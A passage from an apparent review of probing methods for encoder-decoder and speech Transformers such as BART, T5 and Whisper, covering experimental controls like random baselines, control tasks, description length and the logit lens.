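The mask and the shift can't fully explain the differences in segmentation scores across models. Among models without a causal mask, BERT scores between 0.30 and 0.56, T5's encoder scores between 0.26 and 0.40, and ALBERT drops to 0.11 at its last layer. GPT-2 has a causal mask but needs no shifted copy, and it scores between 0.35 and 0.42, well above the 0.10 at BART's first decoder layer. The shift may therefore lower scores beyond the effect of the mask. Retraining the decoder probes with the segmentation labels moved by one position would test this with little compute.

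### What is left of the T5 result

T5's decoder does have a weakness that doesn't depend on segmentation. It scores 10 points below the encoder at choosing the next sentence and 0.07 below it on sentence ordering. Both scores fall further in the decoder's upper layers, reaching a next-sentence accuracy of 0.68 and an ordering correlation of 0.20 at the last layer. On connectives, nucleus-or-satellite decisions and relations, the encoder and decoder differ by at most 0.02.

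A difference in pretraining may explain part of this. BART's decoder learns to write out the whole repaired passage, while T5's learns to write only the missing pieces. If T5's decoder received a full copy of the text as its prefix, that input was unlike anything in its pretraining, and its scores may reflect the unfamiliar input more than any general limit on decoders.

Comparisons between T5 and the other models are less reliable. Koto and colleagues chose models of similar size so that size wouldn't confound the results, and their main table lists T5 at 110 million parameters. But their appendix names the version they used as t5-small, which has only about 60 million. This discrepancy weakens their observation that T5 did poorly despite having the most training data of the seven models, though it doesn't affect the comparison of T5's encoder with its own decoder.

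They also found similar patterns across layers in a larger BERT and in BERT models for Chinese, German and Spanish. They did not repeat these checks on BART or T5, so the evidence about the encoder and decoder comes from one version of each model and only from English.

### Connectives and arguments in BART

In a later study, *How Does Pretraining Improve Discourse-Aware Translation?* (2023), Huang, Wang and colleagues trained probes on BERT, GPT-2 and BART to name the relation between two adjacent spans of text. They used 19 labels based on the Penn Discourse Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English text. BART did best, peaking at layer 9, the third layer of its decoder, although no layer of any model reached an accuracy of 0.6.

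They then probed connectives and their arguments separately. In "She stayed home because it rained", the connective is "because" and the arguments are the two clauses it joins. In the encoder, accuracy fell from layer to layer for both. In the decoder, it rose for arguments and dropped sharply for connectives, until it was higher for arguments at layer 11. Whether the decoder appears to gain or lose discourse information therefore depends on which part of the text is probed.

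Both trends would make sense if the two probes measured different things. A word like "because" nearly determines the relation, so a probe on its vector mostly tests whether that vector still identifies the word. In a decoder's upper layers, the vector has to help predict the next word and may hold less information about the current one. The arguments contain no such word, so a probe has to find the relation in what their vectors have picked up from the rest of the text. This doesn't explain why accuracy rose through the encoder when the probe received the whole text, even though it fell for each part. Perhaps the connective and arguments together provide information that neither provides alone.

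Huang and colleagues also tested whether the probe results matter for translation. They adapted an English BART to translate Chinese into English, training one layer at a time with the others frozen. The BLEU scores were 5.27 for layer 1, 5.46 for layer 6, 6.03 for layer 9 and 5.66 for layer 12, compared with 6.53 when they trained all layers. They interpret these scores as consistent with the probe results.

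The agreement is weak evidence that discourse information explains the differences in translation quality. All these BLEU scores are very low, and a system initialized from a multilingual BERT reached 12.90 on the same task. The experiment covered only four of BART's twelve layers, and the two that did best are both in the decoder. Decoder layers have a cross-attention step that encoder layers lack, so training a decoder layer lets the model change how it accesses the Chinese text. That could improve the translation regardless of what the layer represents about discourse.

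### Predicting omissions from the encoder

The probes described so far predict labels that linguists assigned to a text, but a probe can also predict what the model itself will do. In *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024) studied systems that turn database facts into English. The input is a set of triples in a format called RDF, each with a subject, a property and an object, such as "Nurhan Atasoy, residence, Istanbul". The output should mention every entity in the input, but often doesn't. In one of their examples, BART leaves out Turkey (an omission) and turns Nurhan Atasoy into "Guran Ataturk" (a distortion).

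Researchers trained BART on 47,000 pairs of facts and text and collected 71,644 texts that it generated. An automatic method flagged possible omissions in all of them, and three annotators checked 12,886 by hand. A probe received the average of the encoder's output vectors for a set of facts and the encoding of one entity from that set, and had to predict whether BART's text would mention the entity correctly.

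Because most entities appear correctly, a probe that always predicted success would score well on plain accuracy. Faille and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, for which guessing gives 0.5. Their best probe, with two layers, reached 0.85 for omissions and distortions together and 0.77 for omissions alone. It fell to 0.50 when they shuffled the training labels, and the omission probe fell to 0.49 when they gave BART's encoder random weights. To estimate an upper limit, they trained a similar probe to distinguish entities mentioned in the text from entities that were never in the input, and it reached 0.98.

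The probe's balanced accuracy was still 0.82 on entities that BART generates correctly in some texts but omits or distorts in others, so the probe wasn't just memorizing which entities BART tends to get wrong. The study also probed the encoder of T5-small, but only with automatic labels. These labels are probably noisy, because annotators confirmed just 52% of the omissions that the automatic method had flagged in BART's texts (some of the others were distortions).

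Faille and colleagues conclude from these results that the encoder gives a weaker signal for omitted entities and causes some of the loss. A second method, which needs no training, supports this for omissions. They replaced one entity in the input with a symbol for an unknown word and measured how much the encoder's average vector changed. In 68% of cases, replacing an omitted entity changed the vector less than replacing entities that the text mentioned, where chance would be 50%. The figure was 44% for distortions, and 52% for omissions on test facts whose categories were absent from the training data.

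The main result could also mean that the encoder represents an entity well, along with features that lead the decoder to skip it. Faille and colleagues trained a classifier on twelve simple features of the input, without any vectors, and found that an entity's position, its number of occurrences, its role as subject or object and the number of facts were the most relevant to distortions. On omissions and distortions together, this classifier reached an F1 score of 0.76, compared with 0.82 for the probe, so much of the combined result could come from features that the encoder passes on. For omissions alone, the classifier scored 0.37 and the probe 0.69, so in that case the encoder's vectors contain information that the simple features miss.

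They also compared four rules for choosing tokens from the decoder's probabilities, such as always taking the most likely one. The average overlap between the sets of omitted entities was 0.53 to 0.63, where 1 means identical sets, and they infer that the main cause lies elsewhere in BART. But all four rules use the same decoder network, so the comparison doesn't rule out the decoder as the cause. A more direct test would apply the upper-limit probe to omitted entities. If it classified them as absent from the input, the encoder would probably have lost them. Otherwise, the decoder would be the next place to look.

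### Speaker gender in speech translation

In speech translation, the sound of the encoder's input can determine a word of the output. "I was born" becomes "Je suis né" in French for a male speaker and "Je suis née" for a female speaker. The voice is the only clue to the speaker's gender when nothing else in the sentence indicates it.

Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, tested whether encoders keep this clue to the speaker's gender and whether the translations reflect it. They caution that a voice is an unreliable guide to how a speaker identifies, and don't recommend that systems rely on it. They tested three systems that translated English into Spanish, French and Italian. One was a standard encoder-decoder Transformer. The other two, SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot, join a speech encoder to a text translation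 model through an adapter, a component that compresses the speech vectors and maps them into the form the text model takes as input.

A recording produces a long sequence of vectors but has only one gender label. The researchers combined the vectors with an attention step like the decoder's own, except that the query is a single learned vector instead of depending on the words written so far. A linear classifier then predicts the gender from the weighted sum. They compared this probe with three simpler ones, which apply logistic regression to the maximum of the vectors, to their mean, or to the vector at the best of five fixed positions. These are the F1 scores, in percent, on general test recordings:

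| Probe | SeamlessM4T before adapter | ZeroSwot before adapter | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 61.37 | 54.46 | 65.48 |
| Mean | 62.17 | 76.44 | 90.10 |
| Best single position | 71.45 | 64.96 | 83.37 |
| Attention | 75.53 | 89.60 | 92.21 |

Which of the two adapter systems seems to encode gender better depends on the probe. ZeroSwot scores 14 points higher than SeamlessM4T when the probe reads the mean over positions, but 6 points lower when it reads a single position. The probes found gender most easily near the start of the recording in both systems and in the encoder-decoder model, so averaging can weaken the signal.

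After the adapter, even the attention probe found little, with F1 scores no higher than about 62. On recordings where the translation depends on the speaker's gender, the averages over the three languages were:

| System | Probe F1 | Correct gender, women (%) | Correct gender, men (%) | Correct gender, all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T, after adapter | 53.95 | 14.33 | 90.25 | 53.35 |
| ZeroSwot, after adapter | 61.36 | 50.69 | 74.90 | 62.80 |
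| Encoder-decoder | 94.64 | 78.53 | 92.25 | 85.57 |

Probe scores and translation accuracy rise together, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. Fucci and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the models use the speaker's voice when they have no other cue, though they acknowledge that correlation doesn't establish causation. The correlation is also weaker evidence than the $R^2$ suggests, because the nine data points come from only three systems, each in three languages. The systems differ in training data and design as well as in how they encode gender, so any other property with the same ranking across the three would also correlate with accuracy.

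In the encoder-decoder model, the probe recognized about 99% of the women from the encoder's output, yet the translations used the feminine form for only 79% of the words that referred to them. The 79% figure covers only words that the model produced in either the correct or the opposite gender, a little under 60% of the annotated ones. As with verb aspect in the earlier translation experiments, a probe can recover information from the encoder that the output doesn't reflect. Fucci and colleagues suggest that a learned preference for masculine forms sometimes overrides gender cues in the voice. They didn't probe the decoder, so the experiment doesn't show where those cues stop having an effect.

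### Probes of Whisper

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, is also an encoder-decoder Transformer. French spelling makes it possible to test both its encoder and its decoder for whether a word is singular or plural. "Livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so a model that transcribes "les livres" correctly has to get the plural from "les". In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 recordings with such words, all of which their models transcribed correctly. They trained logistic regression probes to predict from the vectors for the ambiguous word whether it was singular or plural. A spoken word covers about 19 encoder vectors on average, so they used separate alignment software to find where each word began and ended.

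Probe accuracy was close to 100% in the decoder and lower in the encoder, where it rose gradually through the layers. But accuracy was also very high in decoders with random weights, which have learned nothing about French. The decoder represents written words, and "livre" and "livres" are spelled differently. Even a random network gives different words different vectors, so the probe can learn which spellings are plural. As Mohebbi and colleagues recognize, the probe is probably using the identity of the word.

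They also found that the gap between encoder and decoder narrows in larger versions of Whisper. Since the decoder probes already score near the ceiling, the narrowing mainly shows that grammatical number is easier to decode from larger encoders. The encoder probes are more informative than the decoder probes because the sound of the target word gives no clue to its number. A low encoder score doesn't necessarily mean the encoder is failing, since the decoder can get the plural from the "les" it has already generated.

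Other studies have probed for properties that a transcript leaves out. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) reports that linear probes on the encoder of Whisper-large-v2 identify which of seven speaking styles a recording has, with accuracy rising from about 51% at the first layer to 83% at the last, where chance is 14.3%. The encoder therefore seems to keep far more information than transcription requires. Some of it might still help, for example if intonation marks a question, but the probe can't show whether the decoder uses it.

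The speaking styles looked almost identical under centered kernel alignment, which compares the overall geometry of two sets of vectors and gives 1 when they match. The score for any two styles was between 0.92 and 1.00 in every encoder layer. This is compatible with the probe result because a linear probe needs only one or a few directions in which the styles differ, even if the vectors vary much more in all the others.

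*Beyond Decodability* (2026) measured this kind of difference by reversing the probe and predicting the vectors from known properties of the speech. In the top layers of a speech model tuned to recognize speakers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds with some success, but information about those sounds contributed almost nothing to reconstructing the vectors. In a model tuned for transcription, the same was true of speaker identity. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much of a representation a property accounts for. A property that accounts for little of the variation could still matter to a decoder if the decoder's cross-attention matrices happen to pick out the direction that encodes it.

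Results from different layers of Whisper's encoder don't fit a simple progression from sound to meaning. According to the review of earlier work in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026), the middle layers are especially informative about unusual pronunciations in accented and pathological speech. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (2025) finds that the final layer's vectors align more closely in meaning across languages. But speaking style, which partly involves sound, is also easiest to decode at the final layer, the only one the decoder reads.

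## Controls that separate the probe from the model

A high probe accuracy can reflect what the model learned, what the probe learned from its own training labels, or how unevenly those labels are distributed. In his review, Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe score of 87.8 is high or low. We can't tell from the score alone or by comparing it with scores for other properties. In *Beyond Decodability*, probes on the speech encoder wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. The two tasks have different label sets and differ in difficulty, so these results don't show that the encoder represents speakers better than sounds.

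### Majority and random-weight baselines

The simplest comparison is with the majority baseline, whose accuracy is $\max_z p(z)$, the share of the most frequent label. Shi and colleagues' voice probe closed 58% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. Some researchers also estimate an upper limit, such as human accuracy or the score of a network trained directly on the property.

A stricter baseline uses a copy of the model with random weights. The researcher records the copy's vectors for the same sentences, trains a new probe on them, and subtracts its score:

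$$\mathrm{Perf}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P) - \mathrm{Perf}(g', f_{\text{rand}}, \mathcal{D}_P)$$

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ran this comparison on ELMo, a pretrained English model with a layer of word vectors and two LSTM layers above it that read in both directions. They kept the trained word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the word vectors and the first LSTM layer:

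| Property | Word vectors | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Phrase label | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Grammatical relation | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Semantic role | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 |

Even layers with random weights mix each word's vector with its neighbours', and a probe can learn to use the mixture. For parts of speech, this mixing accounts for 4.4 of the 6.5 points that ELMo's trained layer gains over the word vectors. For phrase labels, it accounts for only 1.7 of 10.5 points, so the phrase-label results are better evidence that ELMo's upper layers learned something about grammar.

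### Random labels for real words

Random weights test how much the model's training contributes, but a probe can also memorize which words carry which labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by giving the probe a task it could solve only by memorizing. They assigned each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag, drawn in proportion to how often each tag occurs in real text. The word kept that tag wherever it appeared, so "nice" might be labeled a preposition in every sentence.

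They trained the same kind of probe on the real tags and on the random ones, and defined selectivity as the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{Selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

The results for ELMo's first LSTM layer, with 45 tags, were:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
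| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points over a linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so its extra capacity mostly helps with memorizing. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes with hundreds of hidden units are larger than this task requires. The 500-unit probe that Belinkov and colleagues used on translation models falls in that range. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, is a common way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

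Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe is more accurate on ELMo's first LSTM layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to extract there. This is plausible, but the second layer's higher selectivity doesn't show that it represents grammar better. From the first layer to the second, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 on the random tags, so selectivity rises only because words are harder to identify from the second layer.

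In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that selectivity penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language. They also note that the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels test only the probe. Its method, which prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on random tags. By that measure it was the least selective method in the paper, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

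High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe succeeded by memorizing a tag for each word, but the probe could still rely on another feature that correlates with the property being tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that a representation "genuinely encodes" a property. It is also less clear, as Belinkov notes, how to design control tasks for properties of whole sentences, such as voice.

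### Why a layer cannot add information about its input

Pimentel and colleagues' argument for the strongest available probe, which treats probing as an estimate of mutual information, has an awkward consequence for comparisons between layers. Let $S$ be a sentence, $T$ a tag in it, and $R(S)$ the vectors that a model computes from the sentence. Computation cannot create information about $T$ that $S$ lacked. If different sentences always produce different vectors, which is almost certain when the vectors are real numbers, one could also in principle recover the sentence from the vectors. So

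$$I(T;S) \;\geq\; I(T;R(S)) \;\geq\; I\big(T;R^{-1}(R(S))\big) = I(T;S)$$

and all three quantities are equal. The same reasoning applies between any two encoder layers. A layer cannot add information about its own input, and if it keeps different inputs distinct, it doesn't lose any either. When probes for syntactic relations did better at layer 4 of a translation encoder than at layer 1, the relations had become easier to extract, but the total information about them had not increased.

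A decoder layer has two inputs, the decoder states from the layer below and the encoder's output. Cross-attention can therefore add information that the lower decoder states lacked. But the decoder's states can't contain more information than the source sentence and the prefix combined.

To compare a representation with a baseline in these terms, Pimentel and colleagues apply a control function $\mathbf{c}$, which deliberately removes something from the representation, such as the context of a word. They call the resulting rise in uncertainty about the tag the gain:

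$$\text{Gain} = H(T\mid \mathbf{c}(R)) - H(T\mid R)$$

One study estimated how much more uncertainty a probe removes when it uses multilingual BERT instead of fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. A probe on fastText left 0.39 bits and a probe on BERT left 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits. For English grammatical relations, the gain was 0.55 bits.

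The part-of-speech gain was positive in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. A true gain cannot be negative, so the negative figures result from estimation error, even though Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. The theory assumes perfect probes, and the error from real probes can be as large as the effect being studied. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus on measuring ease of extraction. According to Belinkov's review, Zhu and Rudzicz later found that gain and selectivity are almost equivalent criteria in both theory and experiments.

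### Description length

Voita and Titov's minimum description length method is one way to measure how easily a probe can extract labels from vectors. In this setup, Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a good probe makes the message short. But Bob also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to convey it.

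In the version called the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She and Bob agree on its design, random seed and training procedure, and divide the $n$ labels into blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. She sends the first block without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the second. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block. The total is

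$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

Suppose there are 800 words and four possible tags, so that a label costs 2 bits without a probe. With invented costs per label for two encoders, the calculation looks like this:

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Bits, encoder A | Bits, encoder B |
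|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 100 × 2 = 200 | 100 × 2 = 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 1.0 = 100 | 100 × 1.6 = 160 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 200 × 0.5 = 100 | 200 × 1.0 = 200 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 400 × 0.25 = 100 | 400 × 0.25 = 100 |
| Total | | 500 | 660 |

Sending all the labels without a probe would take 1,600 bits, so the compression is 3.2 for encoder A and 2.4 for encoder B. The two probes do equally well on the last block, so a standard accuracy test after training might show no difference. The description length is shorter for A because its probe needed fewer examples to reach that performance.

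In Voita and Titov's experiments, description length gave sensible results where accuracy did not. On ELMo's word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random tags, so its selectivity was negative. But the real tags took 173,000 bits to send and the random ones 302,000. The trained layer's accuracy on parts of speech was only 2.1 points higher than that of the layer with random weights, but the random layer's code was 53% longer. The ranking of ELMo's two LSTM layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while their ranking by description length stayed the same.

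Description length still depends on the kind of probe, and it grows with the number of labels to send, so it can be compared only on the same data. It does seem to have some connection with behaviour. According to Belinkov's review, Lovering and colleagues found that models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when its description length was shorter, though this is a correlation.

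Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, combined this method with random-weight baselines at every layer. They measured how easily probes could extract a person's gender from the vectors that BERT, RoBERTa and other encoders produced for short biographies. Gender was easiest to extract at the final layer in all the models. A few layers earlier, though, it was easier to extract from the random copy than from the trained model. Without the baseline, a researcher might have taken any compression at those layers as a sign that training had taught the model to encode gender. (Their printed formula for compression is the inverse of Voita and Titov's, although they also treat higher values as better compression.)

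### When a useless property is still decodable

All of these controls adjust the probe or its baseline. In 2021, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy instead changed the data on which the model itself learns its task. As Belinkov's review describes it, they built control datasets in which every example has the same value of some property $z$. The property can't help the model distinguish one training example from another, so the model has no reason to learn it. They then probed the trained model for $z$ with data in which it does vary:

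$$\mathrm{Perf}(g, f_z, \mathcal{D}_{O,z}, \mathcal{D}_P)$$

where $f_z$ is a model trained on the control dataset $\mathcal{D}_{O,z}$. For a translation model, this could mean training only on active sentences and then probing for active or passive.

A probe could learn to predict the property even though the property was useless for the model's task. This is less surprising given how well probes do on random networks. Passive sentences contain different words from active ones, so an encoder that keeps words distinct gives a probe information it can use to tell the two apart.

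Given this result, finding tense in the encoder is weaker evidence that the encoder learned tense because translation requires it. The control takes a lot of compute because each property requires training a new model. It also doesn't test whether a model uses a property that was useful in training. To test that, researchers have to change the model's internal states. In amnesic probing, for example, they remove a property from those states to see how the output changes.

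### What one representation adds to another

Subtracting a baseline score can mislead when the baseline and the representation contain different parts of a property. Suppose a layer encodes the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. This is exactly the information that plain word vectors lack. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that the layer would still score worse than the word vectors, because most words are unambiguous.

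Their solution is to give the baseline $B$ to both probes. One probe receives the baseline and the representation $R$ joined end to end, and the other receives the baseline and a vector of zeros:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;R]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

The difference measures what $R$ adds to $B$, without penalizing $R$ for lacking what $B$ already provides.

The theory behind this restricts the information to what a chosen family of probes $\mathcal{V}$ can extract, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about a property $Y$ is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any probe in the family can reach:

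$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid R) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[r](y)\right]$$

Unlike mutual information, this quantity can increase from layer to layer. Hewitt and colleagues compare the increase to decrypting a document. The encrypted and readable versions contain the same information about the topic, but a simple classifier can use only the readable one.

They tested the method with linear probes on ELMo and RoBERTa, using each model's word vectors as the baseline. ELMo's two LSTM layers scored 0.20 and 0.16 bits on parts of speech with ordinary subtraction, and 0.22 and 0.20 with conditional probing. Half of the apparent decline between layers therefore came from information the word vectors already provided. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information absent from the word vectors also persisted into much deeper layers than ordinary subtraction suggested. For named entities and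 sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern across RoBERTa's layers.

Small differences in these scores are unreliable. In theory, the conditional score can't be lower than the subtracted one, because the joint probe could always ignore the baseline. But on sentiment, ELMo's first LSTM layer scores 0.17 with conditioning and 0.18 with subtraction.

For an encoder-decoder model, one could use the method to ask what a decoder state $s_t$ adds to the encoder's output $H$ and the prefix $y_{<t}$:

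$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(s_t \to Z \mid H, y_{<t}) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\mid H, y_{<t}) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\mid H, y_{<t}, s_t)$$

Hewitt and colleagues define their measure for any number of known variables, so it can condition on both $H$ and the prefix. With probes of unlimited capacity, the measure would be zero for every property, because the decoder computes $s_t$ from $H$ and the prefix. With linear probes it can be positive, in which case it measures how much easier the decoder has made it to extract the property.

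In the French example, the model at position 3 has received "Il fait" and is about to produce "beau". One probe would receive the prefix and the encoder's vectors for the English sentence, and would predict that an adjective comes next. The other would receive the decoder state as well. Since a linear probe needs an input of fixed length, the researcher would have to condense the prefix and the encoder's vectors, perhaps with an attention step like the one Fucci and colleagues used for speech. This step is the weak point of the design, because if it loses information that the decoder state has kept, the decoder will seem to have added that information. A researcher could check for this by condensing the inputs less drastically and seeing whether the difference between the probes shrinks.

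Hewitt and colleagues did not condition on the encoder's output and the prefix, since the models they studied, ELMo and RoBERTa, have no decoder that reads from an encoder. Belinkov, Koto, Mohebbi and their colleagues did not do so in their decoder studies either, and reported a separate score for each part of the model.

### Predicting the vectors from the properties

The reversed probe in *Beyond Decodability*, called an "encoding probe", lets researchers compare several properties by how much of the variation in the vectors each accounts for.

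The researchers described each short stretch of speech with five sets of features: acoustic measurements such as pitch, the probabilities of different speech sounds, the speaker's identity, syntactic features, and fastText vectors for the words. For text models they used only the syntactic features and word vectors. A ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, then predicted the vectors of each layer. The measure is the unexplained variance, the squared prediction error as a share of the total variation:

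$$\mathrm{UV} = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

To measure how much one set of features contributed, the researchers removed it, refitted the regression and measured how much the unexplained variance rose. If two sets overlap, removing either one raises the unexplained variance only a little, because the other still provides the information they share. The researchers therefore also removed sets in pairs.

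In wav2vec2, the ranking of features by contribution differs from their ranking by decodability. Speakers were easier to identify than speech sounds, but removing speaker identity raised the unexplained variance less than removing the acoustic or phonetic features did. For BERT and the speech models, word vectors contributed more than syntax, but syntax still contributed when the word vectors were included. The researchers infer that syntactic information is not just a by-product of word identity. But FastText vectors only approximate word identity, so some of the syntactic features' contribution may come from information about word identity that the vectors miss.

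Comparisons between sets of features also depend on the size of each set. Compressing the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, to match the number of acoustic measurements, reduced the vectors' contribution to about 57% of its original value. Comparing one set of features across models is therefore safer than ranking different sets within a model. Removing a set also leaves the regression with fewer inputs, but shuffling the set's values, which keeps the number of inputs the same, gave nearly the same results.

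The researchers acknowledge that their method, like ordinary probing, finds correlations and can't show what a model uses. The results also depend on which properties the researcher includes and how the features represent them, and ridge regression may miss non-linear relationships. The experiments cover only speech and text encoders. For a decoder state, the regression would need features of both the source and the prefix, which are often correlated because the prefix translates or transcribes the source.

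### Adapting the controls to decoder states

The majority baseline works unchanged for decoder states. A random-weight baseline requires choosing which parts of the model to randomize. If the encoder is trained and only the decoder is random, the baseline includes whatever source information gets through untrained cross-attention, so the trained model's improvement over it reflects what the decoder learned. If both are random, the improvement also reflects what the encoder learned. Either random baseline can score very high when the probe predicts a property of the newest word in the prefix. Mohebbi and colleagues found this in Whisper, where a random decoder's states still differed between "livre" and "livres".

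Description length is also easy to calculate for a decoder, but a code based on the decoder state should be compared with one based only on the prefix, the words already written. Otherwise the decoder state gets credit for labels that could have been predicted from the prefix.

Control tasks need the most rethinking. The decoder state already contains the embedding of the newest word in the prefix, so a probe that has to tag that word can easily learn a random tag for each word. Selectivity will probably be low regardless of what the decoder learned about grammar.

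Random tags cause a different problem when the probe has to tag the *next* word. At position 3, the probe can predict the random tag of "beau" only if the decoder state indicates that "beau" is likely to come next. Accuracy on the control task then partly measures how well the model predicts words, and subtracting it from accuracy on the real task would remove some of the information the researcher wants to find.

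A better control would keep what the newest prefix word reveals and break the link with everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does something similar for positions in a language model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state, which means copying it into another run of the model, will succeed. Since earlier states succeed more often, a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. This shuffling lowered the probes' scores by 0.284 on average for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

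The equivalent for a French decoder would be to collect all the states whose newest word is "fait" and shuffle the next-word tags among them. Shuffling keeps the same proportions of adjectives, nouns and participles after "fait", so a probe that uses only the newest word would do equally well on the real and shuffled tags. A higher score on the real tags would have to come from the source sentence or from earlier words in the prefix. Grouping the states by their last two or three words would narrow this down further but leave fewer states in each group.

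## Reading layers through the model's own output layer

The last step of a model that generates text is already a trained classifier. It multiplies the decoder's final vector by an output matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then uses a softmax to turn the results into probabilities. A researcher can apply the same step to a vector from an earlier layer and see which tokens get the highest probabilities. This avoids training a new classifier, which could memorize its labels.

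A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced this technique, the logit lens, for GPT models in 2020. In the form given by *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), adapted here to a decoder state $s_t^{(l)}$ after layer $l$, the calculation is

$$p_t^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{LN}_{\text{out}}\big(s_t^{(l)}\big)\right)$$

where $\mathrm{LN}_{\text{out}}$ is the model's final layer normalization, which rescales the vector, and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the output matrix. In the French example, the lens might give "un" as the most likely word after "Il fait" at layer 3 and "beau" at layer 5. Because of the residual connections, an early state may already be partly in the format that the output matrix expects.

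Reading a layer through the model's own output layer often fails at middle layers, a problem that *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes as well documented. A later method, the tuned lens, treats the problem as a rotation of the vectors and trains a matrix and a bias for each layer to correct it. The training target for such a correction is the model's own final prediction rather than an outside label, according to *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026).

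Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, applied the logit lens to the 32 decoder layers of Whisper-large-v3, using 100 recordings in each of six languages. The probability of the token that Whisper finally chose stayed low until about layer 20, then rose sharply. They also recorded a "saturation layer", the earliest layer whose top token matches the final choice and stays the same from then on. (Their printed formula leaves out the second condition, so it would also count an early match that later disappears.)

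The logit lens doesn't work on the encoder, because no residual connection joins the encoder to the decoder. Encoder vectors enter the decoder only through the cross-attention matrices, so they need not be compatible with the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$.

### Projecting encoder and decoder states to words

Xu, van Genabith and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers*, dealt with this by learning a small correction. They trained the base Transformer to translate English into German and then froze it. For each layer they trained a 512 × 512 matrix $P$ that maps the layer's vectors to the input of the frozen output matrix:

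$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_{\text{out}}\, P\, h)$$

$P$ has 262,144 weights, while an ordinary linear probe for a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens would need about 16 million. $P$ can rotate and stretch the vectors, but it has to use the directions that the model has already assigned to words.

For decoder layers, Xu and colleagues used teacher forcing and asked for the next German word. For encoder layers, they first had to determine which German word each English vector should produce. They took this from the model's own cross-attention. Six decoder layers with eight heads each give 48 alignment matrices $A_i$, which contain the attention weight for every pair of source and target words. The researchers learned one number $w_i$ for each matrix and combined them:

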